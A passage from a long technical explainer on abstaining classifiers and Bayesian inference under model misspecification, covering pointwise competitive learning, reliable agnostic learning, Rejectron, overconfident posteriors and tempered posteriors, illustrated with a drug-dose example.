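| 30,000 | 13 | 3, 4, 5 and 11 | 1 and 2 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 4 | all ten |

With 100,000 examples, the learner recommends dose 9, which is toxic. Its guarantee still holds, because t = 4 recommends dose 9 too. The training set contains about 10,000 labels for dose 9, all of them negative, but the learner uses them only to compute each rule's total error. More data has also made the learner less safe, since it gave no wrong answers with 30,000 examples and is wrong on 30 percent of inputs with 100,000.

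The formula for the margin is very conservative. It takes about 57,000 examples to bring the margin below 10 points, the gap between the best rule and the next best. With Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,200 are enough for a class of only 11 rules. Wiener and El-Yaniv note that their approach works with other bounds of this kind. In this example, a tighter bound would only make the wrong answers start after fewer examples.

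The best hypothesis overall can also do badly on the inputs that are answered. On doses 8 to 10, t = 4 is always wrong and t = 11 is always right. El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore called their 2011 guarantee "weakly optimal". On the answered inputs, it matches the error of the hypothesis that is best overall, while a stronger guarantee would match the error of whichever hypothesis is best on those inputs.

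### How often the learner abstains

Wiener and El-Yaniv prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner is pointwise competitive and its answer rate is at least

$$1 - \beta_1\,\theta\,(4\sigma)^{\beta_2}$$

The constants β₁ and β₂ come from the Bernstein condition, which requires any hypothesis whose true error is within r of the best to disagree with the best hypothesis on at most a fraction β₁r^β₂ of inputs. If several hypotheses each differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of inputs, then they do not all agree on at most a fraction θr of inputs, where θ is the disagreement coefficient.

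The proof first shows that, with high probability, every kept hypothesis has a true error within 4σ of the best. By the Bernstein condition, each of them then differs from the best hypothesis on few inputs. By the definition of θ, it follows that all of them make the same prediction on all but a few inputs.

For thresholds on a line, θ is 2 for every distribution, but for many classes it is infinite. For linear classifiers on inputs from a finite mixture of Gaussians, the share of abstentions shrinks roughly like 1/√m when β₂ = 1. Without noise or misspecification, it shrinks roughly like 1/m, so answering the same share of inputs takes far more data under the agnostic guarantee.

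The Bernstein condition is easy to satisfy when the class contains the true function and harder when it doesn't. Suppose the drug helps only at doses 5 to 7. Rule 5 is then wrong on doses 8 to 10, and rule 11 is wrong on doses 5 to 7, so both have an error of 30 percent. They disagree on six of the ten doses, which violates the condition. No amount of data can separate them, so the learner always abstains on doses 5 to 10. Wiener and El-Yaniv give limited label noise as a typical case in which the condition holds, but here it fails even though the labels have no noise. Limited noise is enough only if the class also contains the function that the noise obscures, which is the realizability assumption.

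In this tied case, the learner happens to abstain on every dose that its best rules get wrong. If the drug also helps at dose 4, the tie breaks in favour of t = 4, and with enough data the learner recommends the three toxic doses.

Wiener and El-Yaniv point out that a pointwise competitive learner cannot overfit, so H can be as rich as the user likes. But as with version spaces, a richer class has more hypotheses that can disagree, and its larger v also widens the margin. The learner may therefore never answer.

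Replacing unanimity with a large majority would produce more answers, but it would break the guarantee. The best hypothesis might disagree with all the others on a rare input and be outvoted there, however large a majority is required. Freund, Mansour and Schapire (2004) used a weighted vote and proved a different guarantee. As Wiener and El-Yaniv report it, the probability of a wrong answer is at most about twice the error of the best hypothesis, and under some conditions the abstention rate is at most about five times that error. If the best hypothesis has an error of 2 percent, the limits are 4 and 10 percent. In the drug example, the limits are 60 and 150 percent, which makes them almost useless.

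### A support-vector approximation

The strategy is hard to implement as stated. When no linear classifier fits all the training labels, finding the one with the fewest errors is computationally hard, and checking agreement seems to require examining infinitely many hypotheses.

El-Yaniv and Wiener remove the second difficulty by testing one new input at a time, as they did in the noise-free case. The learner finds the lowest training error among hypotheses that give the input the opposite label from ĥ. The input's "disbelief index" is the amount by which this error exceeds ĥ's own training error. A high index means that every hypothesis giving the opposite label fits the data much worse than ĥ does. If the index is at most 2σ, some kept hypothesis disagrees with ĥ, so the learner abstains.

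In the drug example, the index is 10 points for both dose 5 and dose 9, because the best rule that labels either one negative is t = 11. The learner is right about dose 5 and wrong about dose 9, and the index does not distinguish them.

They get around the first difficulty by approximating the lowest-error classifier with a support-vector machine, a standard method that fits a boundary with a wide gap between the two classes. They penalise training errors very heavily, so that the result comes close to minimising them. To force a label on a new input, they add that input to the training set with ten times the weight of all the other examples combined. The index varies a lot from sample to sample, so they compute it on 11 random resamples of the data and take the median.

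Wiener and El-Yaniv compared the disbelief index with the usual method, which abstains on the inputs nearest the classifier's boundary, on six medical datasets. They used 100 training examples and usually 200 test cases, and averaged the results over 500 random splits. With linear classifiers, the disbelief index gave lower error at the same answer rate on five datasets, and on the sixth, a hepatitis dataset, the two methods were indistinguishable. On the Pima dataset, the usual method's error stayed at or above 8 percent however often it abstained, while the disbelief index's error fell steadily to zero as it abstained more. Wiener and El-Yaniv later repeated the comparison with curved boundaries and found that the disbelief index had a significant advantage on all six datasets.

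These experiments support using the index to rank inputs, but they do not test the guarantee. With 100 examples, the margin in the formula is more than 190 percentage points even for v = 1, so the strategy covered by the proof would have abstained on every input. The new method is also much slower, because it must fit new classifiers for each input.

### Limiting the errors themselves

When a pointwise competitive learner answers, it repeats the best hypothesis's errors. *Reliable Agnostic Learning* (Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, 2012) instead limits the learner's errors directly, without any assumption about the true function. It compares the learner only with classifiers that make no errors of the kind the user wants to avoid.

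One version suits spam filters, where deleting a real message is much worse than letting spam through. The learner's false positive rate must be at most ε, and it may miss at most ε more spam than the best hypothesis with no false positives. In the fully reliable version, the learner must avoid both kinds of error and may abstain. It is compared with the classifier that abstains least often among those in a given class that are never wrong when they answer.

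In the drug example, suppose each abstaining classifier consists of two thresholds and answers only where they agree. One threshold must have no false positives, which leaves only t = 11. The other must have no false negatives, and the best such threshold is t = 4. The two agree on doses 1 to 3, which they label negative, and disagree on doses 4 to 10. Each dose makes up 10 percent of inputs, so if ε is below 10 percent, a learner that meets the guarantee can't be wrong on any dose. Under misspecification, this learner abstains more often, whereas the low-error strategy becomes less accurate.

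Kalai and colleagues get such a learner from an ordinary one by flipping each positive training label to negative with probability slightly below one half. A false negative then adds very little to the error on the changed labels, and one false positive adds as much as 2/ε false negatives, or 200 if ε is 1 percent. Any algorithm that comes close to the lowest error in the class will therefore avoid false positives. A similar learner avoids false negatives, and *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (2014) restates their theorem that being able to learn both ways is enough for full reliability. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) lists simpler substitutes, such as giving negative examples more weight.

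Learning with the lowest possible error takes a lot of computation, so efficient versions exist only for particular classes and distributions. The limit ε also applies to the average over future inputs, which must come from the training distribution. If dose 9 makes up half a percent of cases and ε is 1 percent, the learner may recommend it in all of those cases without exceeding the limit.

*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) lets the user set a separate error limit for each class, such as missing at most 5 percent of sick patients and wrongly flagging at most 5 percent of healthy ones. The learner picks two regions, one that must contain nearly all the sick patients and another that must contain nearly all the healthy ones. It abstains where the regions overlap and tries to make the overlap small.

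The guarantee assumes random examples and a class in which some pair of regions meets the limits. The second assumption is weak, because a region that includes every input always qualifies. In the drug problem, with thresholds and limits of 5 percent, the learner again answers only on doses 1 to 3. From n examples, the learner can get within about √(v/n) of the lowest abstention rate possible in its class, and provably no learner can do much better in general. The learner may exceed each limit by a similar amount, but if it randomises, the limits hold on average over its random choices.

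In their experiments, neural networks trained this way abstained less often than an earlier method by Lei (2014), which thresholds estimated class probabilities. The average abstention rate fell from 35 to 26 percent on data from 310 patients with and without spinal disorders, and from 60 to 43 percent on 19,020 simulated telescope events. Error rates were close to the 5 percent limits, sometimes slightly above. But those rates count abstentions as correct, and on the telescope data up to about 8 percent of the answers given were wrong.

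### Putting a price on abstention

Chow's rule, from 1970, assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a loss of c, below one half, to an abstention. If an input is positive with probability p, the better guess is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The rule is to answer when that probability is at most c and to abstain otherwise. This minimises the expected loss, but only if p is known for every input.

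A wrong probability model leads to wrong decisions about when to abstain. In the earlier example of a drug that helps 90 percent of younger patients and 30 percent of older ones, suppose that nine in ten patients are younger and c is 0.2. With the right probabilities, the rule abstains only on the older patients. If the learner doesn't record age, it estimates an 84 percent chance that the drug will help any patient, so it never abstains and its predictions are wrong for 70 percent of older patients.

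In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Zhu (2023) studies a learner that chooses which inputs to have labelled. Each abstention counts as a loss of ½ − γ, slightly less than the expected loss of a random guess. The learner keeps all the probability functions in its class that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one. It abstains if all their predictions for an input lie within γ of one half. Otherwise, it requests a label only if the predictions fall on both sides of one half.

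Abstaining saves labels because the learner no longer has to decide close calls. Distinguishing a probability of 0.501 from one of 0.499 takes on the order of a million labels. A learner that may abstain on both only needs to estimate the probability to within about γ, which takes on the order of a hundred labels for γ = 0.1. For linear functions of d features, Zhu's algorithm needs on the order of d²/γ² labels, up to logarithmic factors, to bring its expected loss within ε of that of the best classifier that never abstains.

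This result assumes that the true probability function is in the class. Zhu also proves a version for misspecified classes, which requires the approximation error D to be at most ε. For linear functions of d features, the limit on the excess cost grows from ε to the order of ε × d, again up to logarithmic factors. To keep the excess cost within 1 percent with 20 features, the class would need to contain a function accurate to about 0.05 percentage points everywhere, ignoring constants and logarithms.

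### Test inputs from a different source

All the guarantees so far in this section concern errors on inputs from the training distribution. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the test inputs to come from anywhere, including from an adversary who has seen the classifier. One of its examples is a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 that then has to read scans of patients with COVID-19.

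The Rejectron algorithm receives labelled training examples and the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs. It fits a classifier h to the training data, then searches the hypothesis class H for a function that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects every test input on which the two differ, and repeats the search until it finds no more such functions. So if an adversary finds one input that h gets wrong and submits it thousands of times, the copies form a cluster that the algorithm can detect.

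If the true function is in H, the algorithm can't stop while h is wrong on many of the test inputs it still accepts. The true function agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on those test inputs, so the search would find the true function or something better. For thresholds, with 100,000 training examples and as many test inputs, the theorem limits wrong answers to about 6.3 percent of test inputs, with 95 percent confidence. It also limits rejections to about 3.2 percent of inputs from the training distribution. Rejections of test inputs can't be limited this way, because all of those inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) calls this the first work with abstention guarantees for every class of finite VC dimension under such a change of distribution.

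The argument fails when the class doesn't contain the true function. Suppose Rejectron learns thresholds from the ten doses and picks t = 4, and every test patient gets dose 9. In its default setting, the algorithm considers only functions that agree with t = 4 on all the training inputs. Every other threshold disagrees with it on some training dose, so the algorithm rejects nothing and is wrong about every test patient. A more lenient setting, which weighs disagreement on training and test inputs equally, would reject doses 4 to 9. That would prevent the errors at dose 9 but also reject all four doses that help.

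Goldwasser and colleagues recommend a more lenient setting for misspecified classes. Their guarantee for it assumes that a single function in H has an error of at most η on both the training and the test distribution, and that the user knows η. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η in this setting, and that Rejectron comes close to this bound. An η of 1 percent gives a √η of 10 percent. When every test patient gets dose 9, the best choice for both distributions is t = 11, which is wrong on 40 percent of training inputs and on no test inputs, so η is 40 percent and √η is 63 percent. An adversary who concentrates on the inputs where the class is wrong can therefore raise η until the guarantee is nearly worthless, and the user can't measure η from unlabeled test inputs.

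## Bayesian posteriors that grow certain of wrong models

A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses allow for noise never rules any of them out completely, so its set of remaining hypotheses can't become empty as a version space can. But posterior probabilities add up to 1, so when the data count against one hypothesis, probability shifts to the others, even if they also fit badly. The learner can therefore become almost certain of a hypothesis that is far from the truth, and it then stops abstaining.

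### The closest hypothesis wins

The posterior favours the hypothesis closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If g(y) is the true probability of an outcome y and f(y) is its probability under the hypothesis, the divergence is

$$D(g, f) = \sum_y g(y)\,\log\frac{g(y)}{f(y)}$$

This is the average amount per observation by which the hypothesis's logarithmic score falls short of the true distribution's. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

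By Bayes' law, each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. After n independent observations, the odds of h₁ against h₂ are roughly

$$\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}\; e^{\,n(D_2 - D_1)}$$

with random variation of order √n in the exponent. If h₁ is closer, the odds in its favour grow exponentially. Only the difference between the two divergences matters, so D₁ itself can be large.

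Suppose 20 percent of a factory's parts fail, and the learner has two hypotheses, a failure rate of 0.1 percent and one of 70 percent. Their KL divergences from the true distribution are 0.88 and 0.53. After 100 parts with 20 failures, the odds in favour of the 70 percent hypothesis have grown by a factor of about a quadrillion, even though its rate is off by 50 percentage points and the other's by about 20. KL divergence is large when a hypothesis gives a common event a probability near zero, so the hypothesis with the smallest divergence need not be the most accurate one for the user's purpose.

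Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a particular set of hypotheses. For independent observations, these are the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. The set may contain more than one hypothesis, and the posterior need not converge within it. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters, adding conditions on the model's complexity and on how much prior probability lies near the closest point.

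### Intervals with the wrong width

The posterior can become certain too early even when it converges to a useful value. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior for a parameter approaches a normal distribution when the model is correct and reasonably smooth. A 95 percent credible interval, which holds 95 percent of the posterior, then contains the true value in about 95 percent of datasets.

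Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior still approaches a normal distribution when the model is wrong. Its centre is the usual maximum-likelihood estimate, which converges to the closest parameter value. Its width, however, follows from the model's assumptions. For a single parameter and n observations,

$$\text{posterior variance} \approx \frac{1}{nV}, \qquad \text{variance of the estimate} \approx \frac{S}{nV^2}$$

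V measures how sharply the KL divergence rises around its minimum, and S is the actual variance of the log-likelihood's slope across observations. When the model is correct, S equals V and the two variances match, but they can differ by any factor when it is wrong.

Suppose a learner estimates an average from normally distributed measurements, assuming a variance of 1 when the real variance is 9. Then V is 1 and S is 9. With a flat prior, the 95 percent credible interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the sample mean, whose actual standard error is 3/√n. The interval contains the true average only if the sample mean is within 1.96/3, or 0.65, standard errors of it, which happens about 49 percent of the time. The sample size cancels out, so coverage is the same with a hundred measurements as with a million. If the real variance were one ninth instead, the interval would be three times too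 wide and would almost always contain the true average.

A learner might abstain until its 95 percent interval extends no more than 0.1 on either side of its estimate. This takes 385 measurements under the assumed variance but would take 3,458 under the true variance. When the learner starts to answer, its estimate is off by more than 0.1 in about 51 percent of runs. The estimate converges to the true average, so more measurements would correct it, but a KWIK learner receives no more labels once it stops abstaining.

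More data may not reduce false certainty when the question is yes or no. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) considers a learner that must decide whether a weighing balance has a positive or negative bias, when in fact it has none. If the learner assumes the correct variance, it becomes more than 99 percent sure of one sign in about 2 percent of large datasets. If the real variance is nine times what the learner assumes, the paper's formula puts this share at about 44 percent, and neither share falls as the datasets grow.

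In *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, Brunel (2026) proved versions of the theorem for correct and misspecified models that assume a concave log-likelihood and log-prior instead of the usual smoothness conditions.

### Two wrong coins

In another of Yang and Zhu's examples, a learner tosses a fair coin and has only two hypotheses: the probability of heads is 0.4, or it is 0.6. Both have the same KL divergence from the truth, and the learner gives them equal priors. After x heads in n tosses, the posterior odds of 0.6 against 0.4 are

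$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{2x-n}$$

The odds in favor of 0.6 are 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. If heads lead by 12, the odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and the posterior probability of 0.6 is above 99 percent. In 10,000 tosses, 5,006 heads give that lead. But chance typically moves the number of heads by about 50 in either direction, and 5,050 heads give odds of about 400 quadrillion to 1.

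| Tosses | Runs in which one hypothesis gets over 99 percent |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72.8% |
| 10,000 | 91.2% |
| 100,000 | 97.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.1% |

The posterior is equally likely to favor either hypothesis. If the tosses continue, it eventually switches from near certainty in one to near certainty in the other, and it never settles.

A learner that answers at 99 percent certainty will output 0.4 or 0.6 and be off by 0.1. Under KWIK it abstains until heads or tails leads by 12. This is certain to happen eventually and takes 144 tosses on average. From then on the learner always gives the same answer. If one of the hypotheses were true, the average would be about 59 tosses, so a long run of abstentions is at most a weak sign that both are wrong. Li and colleagues' coin learner, which isn't limited to two values, would estimate the probability to within 0.05 after 738 tosses, with 95 percent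 confidence.

The same problem can occur without a tie between the hypotheses. If they are 0.42 and 0.6, then 0.42 is closer to the truth and the posterior favors it in the long run. But Yang and Zhu find that after 1,000 tosses, 0.6 has a posterior above 99 percent in 14.8 percent of datasets. That share stays above 1 percent for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. A learner that stops as soon as it is 99 percent certain settles on 0.6 in more than a third of runs. The problem goes away if both hypotheses err in the same direction, as with 0.4 and 0.42, where the better one dominates.

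*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, notes that statisticians are usually content with ordinary Bayesian inference for continuous parameters, and that problems arise when comparing discrete models. It adds that one can embed discrete models in a continuous space or divide a continuous model into discrete ones. In the coin example, a class that contains every probability from 0 to 1 works well because it includes 0.5, but a class that omits those between 0.4 and 0.6 fails in the same way as the pair, even though it is also continuous. Yang and Zhu obtain the same split between two normal models that each have a free mean and a wrong fixed variance.

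### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain a puzzle in phylogenetics, the study of evolutionary family trees. Biologists routinely compute posterior probabilities for possible trees, and most come out at 100 percent. In the first such calculation, 739 DNA sites from five species of great apes gave one tree a posterior of 0.9999. That tree was biologically reasonable, but in other cases different genes, or different models of how DNA changes, have strongly supported contradictory trees.

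They explain that every tree comes with a model of DNA change, and the model is wrong whichever tree is right. They simulated DNA from four species in which some sites changed faster than others, then analysed it with a standard model that assumes one rate for all sites. When all four species split from a common ancestor at the same moment, the three possible branching trees were equally wrong. With enough data, almost all the posterior probability went to one tree, and each tree was favoured in about a third of the simulations.

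They also simulated a case in which one of the trees was correct, but the branch that distinguished it from the others was very short. The table gives results from 1,000 simulated datasets at each length.

| Sites in the DNA sequence | A wrong tree gets over 99 percent | The true tree gets under 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 16.6% | 25.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.7% | 10.2% |
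| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

With enough sites, the posterior favors the true tree. But a biologist who reports a tree only when its posterior probability is at least 99 percent would report a wrong one about four times as often with 10,000 sites as with 1,000.

These simulations show that a wrong rate model can produce spurious certainty, but not that it accounts for the extreme posteriors in real studies. Yang and Zhu consider another explanation, that sites in a gene depend on one another, so the data contain less information than the model assumes. The problem should then be worse in genes than in stretches of DNA with no known function, whose sites are freer to change independently, but Yang and Zhu report evidence of the opposite.

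One proposed remedy is to give some prior probability to the tree in which all the species split at once. In the coin example, this would mean adding a third hypothesis of 0.5. Even with a prior of 1 percent, this hypothesis would typically be close to certain after 1,000 tosses, because the learner's prior now includes the truth. Some guarantees for AI systems rest on a similar assumption, called a grain of truth. In the four-species simulation the remedy would fail, because adding the right tree doesn't correct the rate model. Under the wrong rate model, the best-fitting length for the extra branch is about 0.01 expected changes per site, although its true length is zero, so the posterior would still favour the branching trees.

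### A posterior that never reaches the best hypothesis

In these examples, the posterior at least ends up on one of the closest hypotheses. In *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford (2007) proved that this can fail when the hypothesis class is infinite. In their construction, a Bayesian learner stays worse than the best hypothesis in its class no matter how much data it gets.

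A fair coin toss determines each label, and each example is either easy or hard. One good classifier errs at random on 20 percent of all examples. Infinitely many bad classifiers are right on every easy example, and each guesses independently on the hard ones. If 70 percent of examples are hard, each bad classifier has an error rate of 35 percent.

To apply Bayes' law, the learner needs the probability of the labels under each classifier. It assumes that each classifier's error rate is the same on every input, and puts a prior on that rate.

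1. A given bad classifier guesses all the hard examples correctly with probability 2^(−0.7m). With infinitely many to choose from, some will have made no errors at all, and the first of these appears after roughly 2^(0.7m) classifiers.
2. The prior falls slowly along the list, so this lucky classifier still has a prior of roughly 2^(−0.7m). It fits the labels perfectly, so it loses almost nothing more.
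3. The good classifier has a substantial prior, but it was wrong on 20 percent of the labels. Even with its error rate set to 20 percent, it gives the observed labels a probability of only about 2^(−0.72m).

The lucky classifier therefore gets far more posterior probability than the good one. Its predictions will fail on new data, but by then other classifiers further down the list will have fitted all the data so far by luck.

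When the best error rate is 20 percent, the single most probable classifier in this construction can have an error rate of up to about 36 percent. Grünwald and Langford prove that a learner that averages over the whole posterior can have an error rate of nearly 26 percent, and they suspect that it can be as high as for the single classifier. The misspecification can be arbitrarily slight, because for any positive KL divergence, some version of the problem has a hypothesis exactly that far from the truth.

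A simple rule that is not Bayesian does find the good classifier. It picks the classifier c with the lowest value of

$$\text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(c)) + \ln m}{2m}}$$

A lucky classifier has zero training error, but its square-root term is about 0.49 because its prior is so small. The good classifier's total approaches 0.20 as m grows. The rule therefore penalises a low prior more heavily than Bayes' law does here.

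The result depends on an infinite VC dimension and a slowly falling prior. With a finite class of N classifiers, Bayes does worse in the analysis only while the number of examples is below log₂ N, which is about 20 for a million classifiers. Grünwald and Langford described the problem to three Bayesians in machine learning, and all three said they would convert the classifiers to probabilities in the same way, so the conversion may be less contrived than it looks.

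Abstention would help in this example if the learner used the whole posterior. With one of Grünwald and Langford's example priors, the posterior spreads over a huge number of lucky classifiers that agree on easy examples and split about evenly on hard ones. A learner that required 99 percent agreement would answer only the easy examples, and get them right. If it kept only the most probable classifier, which has a perfect record, it would have no disagreement to detect, so it would answer everything and be wrong 35 percent of the time.

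### Regression with uneven noise

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar failure in a much more ordinary setting. Their learner predicts a number y by averaging over 51 linear models, which use the first 0, 1, 2, ..., 50 input variables. All of the models assume that the data are equally noisy everywhere.

In their simulation, all inputs and the output are zero in half the data points. In the other half, y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus noise with a variance of 1/20. The model class therefore contains both the true relationship and the correct average noise variance of 1/40. The only wrong assumption is that the noise variance is the same for every data point, and the data contain no outliers that could explain the result.

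Over 30 runs, the posterior favoured models with far too many variables. The learner's predictions had large squared errors, which it underestimated. The same learner did very well when the noise had the same average level but was equally strong everywhere. In a related test with polynomial curves, it also did well on uneven data once Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at zero, even though these points lay exactly on the true curve.

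The learner eventually recovered, but later with 100 variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as strong evidence, though not proof, that it would never recover with unlimited variables. They call the setup "evilly chosen", but report a smaller effect even when the noiseless points are moved and given a little noise. Tempered posteriors, which give the data less weight, did far better on the same data.

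Each model must use a single noise level everywhere, but an average of many overfitted models can have a narrow spread at zero, where the models all agree, and a wide spread elsewhere. The average therefore resembles the real data more closely than any single model does. It gets an excellent logarithmic score, mostly from the points at zero, even though its predictions elsewhere are poor.

On one simulated dataset, after about 90 points, the Bayesian average over models was ahead of the best single model by more than 30 units of log score. If the model and prior had been right, such a lead would have had a chance of less than one in ten trillion. A high log score can therefore accompany bad predictions, and a suspiciously high one is a sign of misspecification.

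### When good predictions are enough

One defence of Bayesian inference is that the posterior is correct given the model. If a coin must have a bias of either 0.4 or 0.6, then 5,006 heads in 10,000 tosses favour 0.6 by 130 to 1. Yang and Zhu discuss this view, which treats the certainty as a "user error" because the user left out the true model. They accept that it may be legitimate, but object that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is a bad property in a method of inference. Even the elaborate models of DNA change developed over three decades are all still wrong.

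The defence is logically sound but doesn't help an abstaining learner, which has to decide whether to answer questions about the actual coin. The learner's 99 percent probability is conditional on one of its hypotheses being true. The posterior does not include the probability that none of them is true.

Economists have also questioned whether Bayes' law is the best rule for a learner whose hypotheses may all be wrong. Bervoets, Faure and Renou study such a learner in Berk's setting and describe one way it can gain by departing from Bayes' law, even when it has no other agents to influence.

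A stronger defence is that a model can predict well even if its parameters are wrong. The bound on relative loss described earlier still holds, so over 10,000 tosses the two-coin learner's total log score is at most 1 bit worse than that of the better hypothesis. For some decisions, either hypothesis is good enough. If the user only needs to know whether heads come up more than 20 percent of the time, both give the right answer.

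In some models, the closest hypothesis in KL divergence is also the best one for the task. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that the closest linear model with normal noise has the lowest squared error in its class, and its noise level equals its actual average squared error. Grünwald and Langford prove that, for classifiers with a fixed error rate, the closest hypothesis is the classifier with the fewest errors, paired with its true error rate, as long as that rate is below one half. If the posterior converges to this hypothesis, the learner's estimate of its own error rate becomes accurate.

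Learning the error rate of the best available rule can be enough to make a learner abstain. For the drug that helps only at doses 4 to 7, the best threshold rule, t = 4, is wrong in 30 percent of cases when all doses are equally common. The posterior converges to this rule and its error rate, so the learner is never more than about 70 percent sure of any answer. If it needs 99 percent certainty, it abstains on every dose, including the seven that its rule gets right.

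But the error rate is an average over all inputs, and the learner applies that average to each input. In the regression example, the best model has a noise variance of 1/40 everywhere. Its 95 percent intervals contain every outcome at zero but only about 83 percent of outcomes elsewhere. If future inputs all come from the noisy half, the intervals miss about 17 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

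Now suppose doctors prescribe the toxic doses, 8, 9 and 10, equally often but in only half a percent of cases altogether. The rule t = 4 is then right 99.5 percent of the time, and the posterior converges to it with an error rate of 0.5 percent. Among a million patients, about 1,700 took dose 9, and it helped none of them. The learner still recommends dose 9, because it gives that dose a 99.5 percent chance of helping the next patient.

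## Discounting the evidence and testing the fit

Bayes' law gives every observation full weight, which is appropriate only if the model is correct. Statisticians have two main responses to a model that may be wrong. They can make the posterior less certain, so that an abstaining learner waits longer before it answers, or they can test whether any hypothesis fits the data.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

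A tempered posterior gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power λ, the learning rate, between 0 and 1:

$$P_\lambda(h \mid e) \;\propto\; P(e \mid h)^{\lambda}\, P(h)$$

At λ = 1 this is Bayes' law, and at λ = 0 the learner keeps its prior whatever it sees. For λ between 0 and 1, n observations count for about as much as λn would under Bayes' law.

The learner described earlier assumes a variance of 1 for measurements whose real variance is 9, so its 95 percent intervals for the average contain the true value only 49 percent of the time. With a flat prior, its tempered posterior has variance 1/(λn). The sample mean has a real variance of 9/n, so the two match when λ = 1/9. The interval then extends 1.96 × 3/√n on either side of the sample mean, which restores 95 percent coverage.

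*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) works through the same kind of example. The best λ is the assumed variance divided by the real one, so finding it requires information about the real variance that the original model didn't include. Someone who knew that the variance was 9 could have put 9 in the model. The variance can be estimated from the data, since the sample variance will be near 9, but the model fixes the variance at 1 and its posterior depends only on the sample mean.

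When both hypotheses are wrong, a constant λ only delays false certainty. With λ = 1/9, the learner that must choose between 0.4 and 0.6 for a fair coin needs one side to lead by 102 tosses instead of 12 to become 99 percent certain. That takes about 10,400 tosses on average instead of 144, and the learner still settles on a wrong answer.

Tempering also does little for predictions. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that once the posterior has concentrated, changing λ hardly changes the learner's predictions. In the normal example, after 1,000 measurements with λ = 1/9, the learner has a sound interval for the average. But its predicted variance for the next measurement is still about 1, so its 95 percent interval for that measurement contains it only 49 percent of the time. One remedy they mention is to temper each hypothesis's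 prediction too, which here would give the correct variance of 9.

Tempering also doesn't improve the centre of the posterior. *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation* (2023) shows that, in large samples from regular models with few parameters, tempering leaves the distribution of the posterior mean unchanged. If the estimate converges to the wrong value, a smaller λ widens the interval around that value.

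### Letting the data choose λ

Grünwald and van Ommen choose λ with an algorithm called SafeBayes, which works as follows.

1. List some candidate values, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.
2. For each candidate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Draw a hypothesis at random from that posterior, and work out the expected logarithmic loss of its prediction for the next observation.
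4. Add up these losses and pick the λ with the smallest total.

Step 3 differs from ordinary Bayesian practice, which would score the average of all the hypotheses' predictions. In the paper's regression example with uneven noise, that average had a misleadingly good score, so using it to choose λ tends to give a value near 1. Scoring the overfitted models one at a time shows how badly they predict.

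In a version with polynomial curves and 100 data points, about half of them noiseless, SafeBayes chose a λ of about 0.4 and predicted well where ordinary Bayes overfitted. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did hardly worse than ordinary Bayes. Its drawback is the amount of computation, since it needs a new posterior for every candidate λ at every observation, or 10,000 posteriors for ten candidates and 1,000 observations.

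SafeBayes isn't designed to give correct coverage, however, and in the normal example it doesn't. With a flat prior, λ doesn't affect the posterior's centre, and a wider posterior only increases the expected loss of a random draw. The algorithm therefore picks λ = 1 and leaves coverage at 49 percent. Wu and Martin simulated this example at many levels of misfit and found that SafeBayes's coverage fell quickly as the misfit grew.

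Two of the four methods Wu and Martin compared kept coverage at 95 percent throughout. One of these, by Syring and Martin, resamples the data with replacement many times and computes an interval from each resample. It adjusts λ until 95 percent of those intervals contain the estimate from the original data. In a regression where the noise depended strongly on an input, it was the only one of the four to reach 95 percent. Wu and Martin note that it still has no formal proof.

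No choice of λ helped in the hardest case, which was to estimate the smallest improvement in a diagnostic measure at which patients report feeling better. The estimate came from a logistic model of the wrong shape, and under severe misfit all four methods had poor coverage. The approach that worked dropped the logistic model and defined the posterior directly by how often a cutoff misclassifies patients.

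Other tuning methods can push λ to extremes. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated a regression that omitted a relevant input. With Bayesian cross-validation, the chosen λ shrank roughly like 1/n. This cancels the growth of the data, so the posterior never narrows and an abstaining learner would answer nothing. Some methods, such as splitting the data into a training and a test set, choose an infinite λ with some fixed probability. When this happens, the whole posterior is on a single point and the learner would answer everything.

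### Capping the amount of evidence

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, start from the idea that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of data that the model describes. Instead of conditioning on the exact observations, they condition on the ideal data being close to them in KL divergence. The result, the coarsened posterior, is approximately a tempered posterior with

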